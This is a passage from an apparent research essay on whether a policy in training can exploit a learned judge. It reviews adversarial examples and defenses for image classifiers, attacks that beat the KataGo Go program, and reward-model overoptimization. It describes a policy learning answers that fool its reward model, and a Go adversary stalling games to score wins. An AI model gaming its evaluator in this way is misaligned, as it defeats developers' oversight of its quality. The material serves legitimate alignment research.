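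Two of the experiments are relevant to judges with limited capacity or training. In the first, small networks that could learn to read digits with ordinary training learned nothing useful when trained against a strong attack, and gave every picture the same label. Larger networks had lower loss on attacked pictures. In the second, networks trained against only the one-step attack, with large changes allowed, learned to resist that attack but had no resistance to a search with several steps.

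This second failure, a sudden loss of robustness during training against fast attacks, is called *catastrophic overfitting*. It is still a problem for researchers who want to train with less compute. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a strong fast method collapsed in half of its runs. A safeguard prevented the collapse in all four runs that used it, and a small network then reached 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A retrained judge may therefore have learned to resist only the kind of attack used in its training, and the only way to find out is to test it with a new, stronger attack.

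### Broken defenses and one that held

Most other defenses failed this test. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied, sometimes unintentionally, on making the network's gradients useless to an attacker, for instance by adding random steps or operations that have no gradient. The network's errors remained, and the researchers found them by estimating the missing gradients. They fully defeated six of the seven defenses and partly defeated the other.

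They also pointed out that the attacker has the easier task, because one successful attack is enough to break a defense, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Hiding the gradients would help even less for a judge used in training, since a policy trained by reinforcement learning learns from the judge's scores and doesn't use its gradients.

After this, researchers were expected to design attacks specifically against their own defenses. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen later defenses whose inventors had tried to do so, and broke them all. No single strategy would have worked against every defense, and they concluded that such attacks must always be carefully adapted to the specific defense.

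In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini described a defense from a leading security conference that was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures. The inventors' own attack seemed to raise accuracy to 100%, which should have been a warning that the attack was faulty. Correcting one character brought accuracy down to 5%. Carlini also counted more than nine thousand papers on adversarial examples in ten years and found very limited progress on the central problem.

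These failures are partly due to inadequate testing. They show that inventors overrated their defenses, not that no defense can work. Adversarial training has held up well. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 45.8% in their own tests and 47% in those of Athalye and colleagues. It now has 44.0% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defenses with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. The network still misclassifies more than half of the images under attack, but years of improved attacks have lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points from the original result.

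### The best results as of 2026

A copy of RobustBench from April 2026 lists 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the most robust one published each year, measured by the lowest robust accuracy any known attack has produced.

| Year of publication | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
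| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2022 | 91.6% | 65.8% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the record for accuracy under attack, 73.71%, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked their network first in June 2026. The leaderboard has no entries from 2025 or 2026, so the lack of progress may reflect fading interest as well as the difficulty of the problem. Another network briefly seemed better, with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design reduced that to 73.10%. Four defenses from 2019 and 2020, near the bottom of the leaderboard, get about 90% of ordinary pictures right but less than 2% under attack.

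The best classifier therefore misclassifies about 6% of ordinary pictures and 26% of attacked ones. Attacks lower accuracy more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top-ranked network on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.22% of ordinary pictures and 42.66% of attacked ones.

Making a classifier more robust usually makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 defended networks with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. On ordinary pictures, the defended networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate for the main CIFAR-10 test, 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. About half of the comparisons used a similar design rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the gap for CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points. A judge that loses ordinary accuracy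 may also become easier to exploit in training. In the earlier blind-spot example, the exploit took over completely only because the judge rejected some right answers.

The trade-off has become less severe, though. The table shows that accuracy on both ordinary and attacked pictures rose as developers used larger networks and millions of computer-generated training pictures. These gains in robustness required more computation, and robust networks still lost some accuracy on ordinary pictures.

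Some defenses come with a mathematical guarantee that no allowed change can alter the label, so searching for new attacks within those limits is futile. One such network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, but it classifies only 44.73% of ordinary pictures correctly. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a more scalable method, which averages a network's answers over random noise, typically guarantees protection only against changes too small for people to notice.

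### What more scale would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues set their record while asking whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on synthetic pictures of varying quality, attacking the pictures at every step, which made each step about nine times as expensive as ordinary training. They then fitted *scaling laws*, formulas that predict performance from the resources used. The simplest was

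L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The last term, E, is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. Better synthetic pictures lowered B and E.

According to the formulas, the previous record holder had used too large a network and too few pictures. A network less than a third its size, trained with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one percentage point.

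Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. That was an extrapolation by a factor of nearly a billion from their best network, which had used a little over 10^21 operations. They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computation went into training. Both forecasts were for the training methods of 2024, and the researchers concluded that progress would have to come from better algorithms.

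The team then investigated where the remaining 10% came from. Their best network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 tried to label those pictures. Assuming people would also have correctly labeled every picture the network got right, average human accuracy on all 10,000 would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

People did no better than this because some of the attacked pictures no longer fit their labels. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 to be invalid. Some had become too ambiguous to recognize. Others had been changed to show a recognizable object of the wrong class, so the network and most of the people gave the same "wrong" answer. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy was 96.46%.

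More than a quarter of the network's apparent errors were thus errors in the labels. A gap of 17 points remained on valid pictures, so the network still made many real errors. The human figure comes from three people who worked on the project. It measures how many pictures remain recognizable after an attack on the network, and people might do worse against an attack designed to fool them.

Vision models also become more reliable when they are scaled up without attacks during training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 models and found that ten times as many parameters was associated with a 13.4% lower failure rate, on average, and ten times as much data with a 3.2% lower rate. But the tests used noise, masks and changes of style, and a model that tolerates those can still fail when an attacker searches for its weakest point.

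### Must a classifier have exploitable errors?

The argument's second premise is that a judge of fixed capacity accepts some wrong outputs. Theorists have tried to prove something similar for classifiers, from either the geometry of the data or the size of the network.

The geometric argument uses *concentration of measure*, which means that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional space tends to lie close to the boundary of any large region. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues first worked out the argument for data on the surface of a sphere in n dimensions, in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018). They consider a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the sphere.

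1. The points with any other label then cover at least half of the sphere.
2. Extend that region by a distance ε in every direction. Of all regions that cover half of a sphere, a hemisphere grows the least when extended in this way.
3. In many dimensions, even an extended hemisphere covers nearly everything. The part left over is at most √(π/8) × e^(−(n−1)ε²/2) of the sphere.
4. A point of the chosen class is safe only if it lies in this leftover part. Everywhere else, the classifier either gets it wrong already or can be made to by a change of at most ε.

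For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the leftover part is about one seven-millionth of the sphere. Two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.57 apart, so a change of 0.1 is small. The result holds for every classifier, however large, so it is stronger than the premise requires.

The theorem's weakness is that its guarantee depends on how the data is distributed. It multiplies the leftover fraction by a factor V to get the chance that a random example is safe, where V is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over the sphere. If V is above about seven million, the theorem no longer guarantees any adversarial examples at this distance. Photographs of cats are far from evenly spread over all possible pictures, most of which look like static.

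Shafahi and colleagues also proved a version for pictures whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves the picture a distance of about 1.74. For attacks of that length, the guarantee disappears if the density of a class at any point reaches about two billion times that of a uniform distribution. A class reaches that density if just 31 of its 3,072 values are restricted to half of their possible range and the rest are uniformly random. Neighboring pixels in real photographs are so alike that the true density is likely to be far higher.

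Experiments in "Are adversarial examples inevitable?" suggest that how easily a classifier can be fooled depends more on the data than on the number of dimensions. Even when handwritten digits were enlarged to have slightly more pixel values than CIFAR-10 photographs, classifiers of the photographs were still far easier to fool than classifiers of the digits. The paper calls the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes to an image are measured.

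They also mentioned a possible defense, in which a classifier answers "don't know" over most of the input space. An attacker could still make the classifier useless by pushing ordinary pictures into that region. The defense matters more for judges, because a deceiver gains nothing when a judge refuses to accept an answer. A cautious judge can therefore use it if rejecting some good work is acceptable.

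Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, measured how strongly the geometric argument applies to real pictures. If it were the main cause of classifiers' vulnerability, any region containing 5% of CIFAR-10 pictures would grow to contain most of them when expanded by 8/255 in every pixel value. They searched for the region that grows least and found one that grows only from 5.2% to 6.3%. A classifier that made all its mistakes inside that region would be right on 93.7% of pictures under any attack within the 8/255 limit. An earlier method had put this figure at about 82%.

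The best real network is 20 percentage points below 93.7%, so geometry accounts for little of its vulnerability. But the estimate proves only that a classifier this accurate exists, not that training can find it, since it depends on knowing the correct label of every picture outside the region. The 93.7% figure is also compatible with the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted, because the two studies define an error differently. Prescott and colleagues compare the classifier's answer with the true label of the changed picture, whereas RobustBench keeps the original label even when the attack has changed what the picture shows.

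In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved conditions under which a robust classifier can exist. If a classifier withstands changes of size ε on all but a small share of the data, at least one class must have nearly all its examples in a region whose volume is at most e^(−nε) times that of the region the classifier assigns to that class, where n is the number of input dimensions. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, that fraction is about 10^−133. This concentration is necessary but not sufficient, because two classes might be concentrated in the same place. If the concentrated regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, since it can give each region's label to every point within ε of that region.

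This fits Shafahi and colleagues' theorem, because data packed so tightly have an enormous V. Pal and colleagues argue that natural images are probably packed this way, since people recognize them robustly. Their proof, too, gives no general way to find the classifier.

### The size of the network

The second group of results concerns capacity, and so comes closer to the premise. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a network with p parameters that fits n training examples in d dimensions. The labels contain some random noise, and the network fits them more closely than it could without memorizing part of that noise. They proved that, for data spread out in a suitable way and a broad range of networks, the output must somewhere change at a rate of at least about

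√(nd/p)

per unit of change in the input, leaving out constants and logarithms. A network needs only about n parameters to memorize the data, but about nd to do so smoothly. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, nd is about 150 million. A network with 1.5 million parameters would then have an output that changes, somewhere, about ten times as steeply as a smooth fit requires.

The largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues used to fit their scaling laws had 316 million parameters, which is above 150 million, and their record network was larger still. Even the record network is easy to fool, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives a necessary size, not a sufficient one. That network also trained on 300 million synthetic pictures, and counting those would raise nd to nearly a trillion. The requirement would be lower if pictures varied in fewer than 3,072 independent ways,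 and it doesn't apply to a network that leaves the noise unfitted. The theorem is good evidence that small networks are less robust, as Mądry and colleagues had found, but it sets no exact threshold for photographs.

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network can need far more parameters to resist attacks on new examples than on its training examples. If the classes are far enough apart for a perfectly robust classifier to exist, a network with roughly nd parameters can resist attacks on all n training examples, where d is the dimension of the data. For some distributions of data, however, the number of parameters needed to resist attacks on new examples grows exponentially with d. This holds even when a flat boundary separates the classes, if that boundary is so close to some examples that an attack can push them across it.

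A robust classifier has to be right throughout a small neighborhood of every example. The number of separate neighborhoods that can fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and each way of labeling them corresponds to a possible task. A network with too few parameters cannot represent all these labelings, so there is at least one task it cannot solve robustly.

For the hardest tasks, the theorem requires a robust network's size to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, and with 3,072 dimensions nobody could build one large enough. Recognizing cats may not be one of those tasks. Li and colleagues also showed that if the data lie on a surface with only k dimensions, a network whose size is exponential in k is enough, though the worst case still requires exponential growth in k. Nobody knows k for photographs or for the answers a language model might write, so the result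 can't be used to estimate how large a robust judge would have to be.

None of these theorems proves that a photograph classifier must have exploitable errors. The evidence for the premise is experimental. After thirteen years of work, the best network for a toy problem still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked pictures, or a fifth excluding those that no longer fit their labels after the attack.

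### Pixel changes and persuasive answers

Attacking an image classifier differs from searching for a persuasive wrong answer, and some of the differences help the deceiver. The attacker of a classifier has to stay close to a particular picture, while a policy can write anything. Adversarial training protects a classifier only against the kind of change used in training. For example, the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues withstood changes of up to 0.3 per pixel but became much weaker soon after that limit. Wrong answers have no comparable limit that a developer could train against.

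In other respects, an image classifier's attacker has more freedom than a policy in training. The attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values by tiny amounts, using gradients to choose the changes. The policy usually receives only scores for complete answers, and it has to produce a misleading answer before it can learn to repeat it. Szegedy and colleagues found that random sampling near a picture rarely reaches adversarial examples, so a policy may also miss many of its judge's errors. Carlini agreed that text might be easier to defend because it allows fewer possibilities than continuous pixel values, but expected a defense for language models to be much harder to evaluate. Carlini could tell within two days whether an image defense worked, but doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model.

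The fixed label also means that an attacker who turns a picture of a horse into a convincing picture of a deer counts as having fooled the classifier. A policy that corrects a wrong answer, however, has done what its developers wanted. Training can therefore lead to better answers, rather than ones that fool the judge, when the policy can produce them and the judge scores them at least as high as wrong ones. Attackers on an image benchmark have no such alternative, so the benchmark's failure rates probably overstate how often a judge of answers would be fooled when the task is easy for the policy.

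Adversarial training needs the correct label for every error the attack finds. For an image classifier, that is the label of the original photograph. For Go programs that train against their own weaknesses, the rules of the game determine the correct result. But before a reward model can be retrained on an answer that fooled it, someone has to recognize that the answer is wrong, which can be difficult on hard tasks.

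## Go programs that lose to weak opponents

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than people do, but researchers have trained opponents that beat it even though they lose to human amateurs. The researchers and KataGo's developer then tried several times to remove the weakness, and the researchers recorded how much computation the attacks and defenses took.

### Why Go should favor the defender

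KataGo's neural network learned from games that KataGo played against itself. Given a board position, it suggests promising moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. The part that produces the estimate is the *value network*. Before each move, KataGo plays out promising lines and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it evaluates per move.

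In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) gave several reasons to expect Go programs to be easier to defend than image or text models. KataGo already plays far above human level, and an opponent has at most a few hundred legal moves per turn. Go is also a zero-sum game, so learning to resist an attacker need not make a program worse at ordinary play. Search can also correct errors by KataGo's network before the program plays a move.

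Self-play should help too, because it trains the program against an opponent trying to win. In theory, an idealized version of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real programs fall short of this. No program can play perfectly in a game with about 10^172 positions, so KataGo was certain to have weak spots. The open question was how hard it would be to find one.

### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

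Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a network, the *adversary*, from scratch against a frozen KataGo.

1. The adversary plays games against KataGo and learns only from its own moves in them.
2. When it searches, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query that network but has no access to the weights.
3. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger opponent, either a later version of the network or one that searches more.

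The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then added a fixed rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The rule removed all such errors because the researchers could state exactly when passing is safe.

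They repeated the procedure against the patched program and found the *cyclic attack*, for which nobody has written such a rule. The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary took the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,223 days. Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of KataGo's training compute, which Tseng and colleagues later revised to 10%. Even when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games.

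Go players capture a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere for too long and loses the ring.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, explained the likely cause in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group's survival usually depends on its *eyes*, enclosed empty spaces that the opponent cannot safely fill. The points diagonally next to an eye usually show whether it is real, but this rule fails for a group that loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in self-play, so the network wrongly applies the rule to them. Wu added that people make the same mistake at first but usually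 learn quickly once somebody explains it.

Apart from this attack, the adversary plays Go poorly. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help, including one in which the bot started with nine extra stones. The weakness extends beyond KataGo, since the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

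### Training on hand-made positions

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against patched networks. It won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

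Tseng and colleagues tested a further-trained cyclic adversary against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The adversary won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 27% when it used 65,536. In one game on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo used 65,536 visits and had completed a loose ring by about move 98. It had its last chance to save the ring at move 210, lost the ring on move 217, and lost the game by 128.5 points.

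Another adversary started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' program that had not yet discovered the ring, and found a different weakness. In this *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from recapturing, which brings a dead group of the adversary's back to life. This adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, which is still a superhuman setting.

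Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. The cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 version of KataGo, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games. The researchers then trained their adversary from May 2023 for another 293 GPU-days. It learned to build a bigger ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

In their summary of this defense, Tseng and colleagues write that it cut the original adversary's win rate to 0%, and that fine-tuning the adversary brought the rate back up to 92% with 8% of the compute used for the defense. The 92% presumably applies when KataGo searches fewer than 4,096 visits. The 8% seems to be the ratio of the adversary's 1,448 GPU-days of extra training to the 18,412 GPU-days that KataGo trained between December 2022 and May 2024. But nearly all of KataGo's training in that period was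 ordinary self-play. If 0.3% of it went into games that started from the special positions, the defense itself took about 55 GPU-days, and the attack took about 26 times as much.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Since each patch stopped the attack it was made for, Tseng and colleagues tried to stop the remaining attacks by training KataGo and the adversary in turn, much as adversarial training does for image classifiers. They started from the KataGo network and the cyclic adversary of 2022. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained on 82% self-play and 18% games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo.

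KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against each adversary, and it stayed resistant to the earlier ones. Each new adversary still found a ring that worked, with a different size, location or set of stones inside. People find these differences subtle and can defend against all the versions in much the same way, but what KataGo learned from one version did not transfer to the next in the same way.

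The ninth adversary won up to 90% of games against the final KataGo, with 26% of the compute that had gone into that program. The researchers also ran two attacks against the final version alone, to check that this result did not depend on having followed KataGo through all nine rounds. One restarted from the early adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. It still developed a cyclic attack, and won 81% of games at 512 visits with 5% of the defended program's compute. The other started from the original cyclic adversary and won 91% after 211 additional GPU-days.

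The defense also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. With both programs at 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the final defended version. Tseng and colleagues had accepted some loss of strength when they chose the training mixture, so this result doesn't prove that making a program more robust must weaken its ordinary play.

### A different kind of network

KataGo's network was *convolutional*, meaning most of its layers combine information only from neighboring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, which would fail for large groups. A *vision transformer* can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play. It reached roughly the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals.

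The transformer had the same weakness. A retrained cyclic adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% at 512 visits. As the transformer became stronger during training, it also became more vulnerable to the original adversary. The researchers now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions that would expose a mistake both sides share.

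This experiment is weak evidence that attacks take little compute, because retraining the adversary took 409 GPU-days and the transformer itself was trained for only 563. It also covers only one fairly small network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports better results for a network that mixes both kinds of layer. On 24 games with ring patterns, this network cut the cyclic adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, the adversary had not trained against the new network, and KataGo's history suggests that retraining could restore much of its success.

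KataGo adopted transformers in 2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, says in its notice *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new network misreads complicated fights less often with the same amount of search. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack on the new network. The latest attacks found, by Tseng and colleagues, predate the change.

### Where the defenses helped

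The table gives the adversaries' win rates at three levels of search by the defended program. The last column compares all the compute behind each adversary, including earlier versions it started from, with all the compute behind the program it attacked.

| Program under attack | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
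| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, bigger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh, from early adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh, from original cyclic | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
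| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

More search almost eliminated some attacks. When the final defended KataGo increased its search from 512 to 4,096 visits, the first fresh attack's win rate fell from 81% to 4%. The gift attack also weakened above about 1,000 visits, probably because the disaster comes within a few moves of the mistake, soon enough for a modest search to find it. The ring in a cyclic attack can take much longer to collapse, and the strongest cyclic adversaries still won often at 65,536 visits.

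The defenses also made attacks harder to find. Against the final defended KataGo, the first fresh adversary stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days and was still nearly powerless against heavy search. More training might still have produced a working attack, since the original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked at high search. Successive patches also did not always increase the compute needed for the next attack. The adversary with the bigger ring needed 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning against the May 2024 KataGo, while its predecessor, which ended up weaker, had needed 1,098 against the December 2023 version.

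Some evidence suggests that the number of exploitable errors can shrink. The adversary that beat the KataGo of December 2023 built nearly the same shape inside its ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that earlier patches had left it fewer options. When Wu added its games to the training data, its win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had after the first patch. Also, none of the characteristic attacks won on boards smaller than 11 by 11, where there are fewer situations to learn and the program can come closer to perfect play. But the adversaries had trained mostly on full-size boards, so they may have missed attacks that work on small ones.

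Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge. Wu still calls the problem unsolved, because the details of a fight combine in so many ways that some configuration will always be missing from the training data. Tseng and colleagues are slightly more hopeful. They found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and infer that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully defend a Go program. This would require faster ways to find varied attacks, or a replacement for self-play that discovers such strategies on its own. Wang and colleagues likewise thought that much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo take too much compute.

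### What the compute ratios mean

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training KataGo against them took 282, so the attacks took about 18 times as much compute as the patches. The ratios of 5% to 26% make attacking look easier because they count all the training that made KataGo superhuman as part of the defense.

If the defender can wait for each attack and then respond, the attacker uses 568 GPU-days in an average round and the defender uses 31. If both start with the same amount of compute, the attacker runs out first. Waiting is acceptable in Go, where the defender loses only a game. A defender who has to be safe in advance must also find the attacks, and so needs about 600 GPU-days per round.

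If there were 100 kinds of ring, each needing its own patch, covering them all in advance would take about 60,000 GPU-days, nearly three times what it took to train the 2022 version of KataGo. An attacker might then find a 101st kind using about 1,000 GPU-days, as much as the ninth adversary's last round of training took, and beat a defender that had used 60 times as much compute. If each patch instead covered 20 kinds, five rounds would be enough and would take about 3,000 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds and new attacks still worked, so either real patches cover fewer than 20 kinds each or there are many more than 100 kinds.

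Nobody has measured how the ratio changes with scale. If it stayed at 5%, the attacker would keep its advantage however much compute the defender used, but a defense with ten times the compute would also take ten times the compute to attack. That could be enough to stop an outsider with limited compute. When the deceiver is a policy in training, the developer supplies the compute for both sides and can stop training the policy before it has had enough to find an exploit.

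### How far a Go program resembles a judge

A Go program contains a learned judge, the value network, which scores positions. The adversary wins by steering the game into positions that the network scores wrongly. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose, often until one move before it lost the ring. Tseng and colleagues isolated a similar error in their vision transformer. They built a ring position on an 11-by-11 board that Black is winning, but at 512 visits the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program also judged the original position correctly.

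Deceiving a Go program is in some ways harder than deceiving a judge of written answers. The adversary has to reach the misjudged position through legal moves against an opponent that is playing to win, whereas a policy writing answers can produce any text. KataGo's training also scores every finished game automatically and correctly. If corrections that were reliable and easy to get were not enough in Go, corrections that are unreliable and hard to get are unlikely to do better for judges of answers, unless something else limits the deceiver.

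Even in Go, the result is reliable only for finished games. While training the gift adversary, the researchers noticed that it prolonged many games to the move limit, at which point the researchers scored the board as it stood. They worried that it would learn to stall in positions that counted as wins only because the game had stopped early. Scoring these games as losses cut the share that reached the limit from 59% to 22%, and a heavier penalty cut it to zero. As with passing, people could describe the flaw exactly and remove it by fixing the rule.

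Other differences make Go easier for the deceiver. KataGo has to move in every position, but a judge need not accept an answer it is unsure about. The adversary could also consult KataGo's network while choosing its moves, although Pelrine won without doing so. A weak player, like the attacker of an image classifier, has no honest way to succeed, so the Go results apply best to tasks the policy cannot do correctly.

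The starting point may matter in Go too. Tseng and colleagues started one adversary as a copy of KataGo, an excellent player of ordinary Go, and trained it to beat the undefended program. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other adversaries had made clear progress. It might have found the ring eventually, but ordinary good play rarely leads to it. Similarly, the language model of Lyu and colleagues almost never produced the offending outputs until the researchers planted them.

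## Reward models under increasing optimization

No rule can score a summary or a piece of advice the way the rules of Go determine the result of a finished game. To train a language model to write better ones, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model on their choices, and use it to judge the language model's answers during training. As training continues, the true quality of the answers often rises for a while and then falls. Researchers have measured how the turning point depends on the reward model, the data and the optimization method.

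### Learning a score from comparisons

A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, r, for each answer. Developers usually assume that a person's chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores predict a 50% chance that a person prefers a given response, a one-point lead predicts 73%, and a two-point lead predicts 88%. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximize the probability of the choices people made. Those choices are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual rate of agreement between annotators at 60–75%.

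A comparison records which answer is better but not by how much. When a reward model scores one answer five points above another, it already predicts the preference with 99% confidence, so the data hardly distinguish a five-point lead from a fifty-point lead. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that a reward model's error can therefore grow without limit even if the model fits the comparisons perfectly.

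Developers then freeze the reward model and train the policy to maximize

average r − λ × KL divergence from the starting policy,

where a larger λ keeps the policy closer to its starting point. As training continues, the policy's answers become less like those that people compared, and the reward model has to score text on which nobody has checked it.

### How true quality rises and falls

Measuring overoptimization requires correct scores for many answers, which would be expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) scored answers with a large reward model instead.

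1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. The "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, scored both answers, and the higher score decided which one counted as preferred.
2. Smaller reward models, the *proxies*, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. They had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
3. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters was the starting point for optimization against a frozen proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
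4. The gold model scored the resulting answers. These scores played no part in the optimization.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gain R in gold score:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants α and β are positive and differ between methods and proxies. Roughly, α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how soon the judge's errors outweigh the improvement.

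For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose their curve from experiments with n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted new results well for n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples, and the gain there is 1.25 standard deviations. With 60,000 samples the gain is still 1.16. It falls to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples.

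For reinforcement learning, the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. If α = 0.8 and β = 0.3, the best distance is about 5.3, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 28 nats, and the gain is about 1.6. The policy returns to its original quality at about 207 nats. These constants are only illustrative, but reinforcement learning did use much more KL divergence than best-of-n for both improvement and decline, so the same number of nats does not represent the same amount of optimization in the two methods. The methods looked more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

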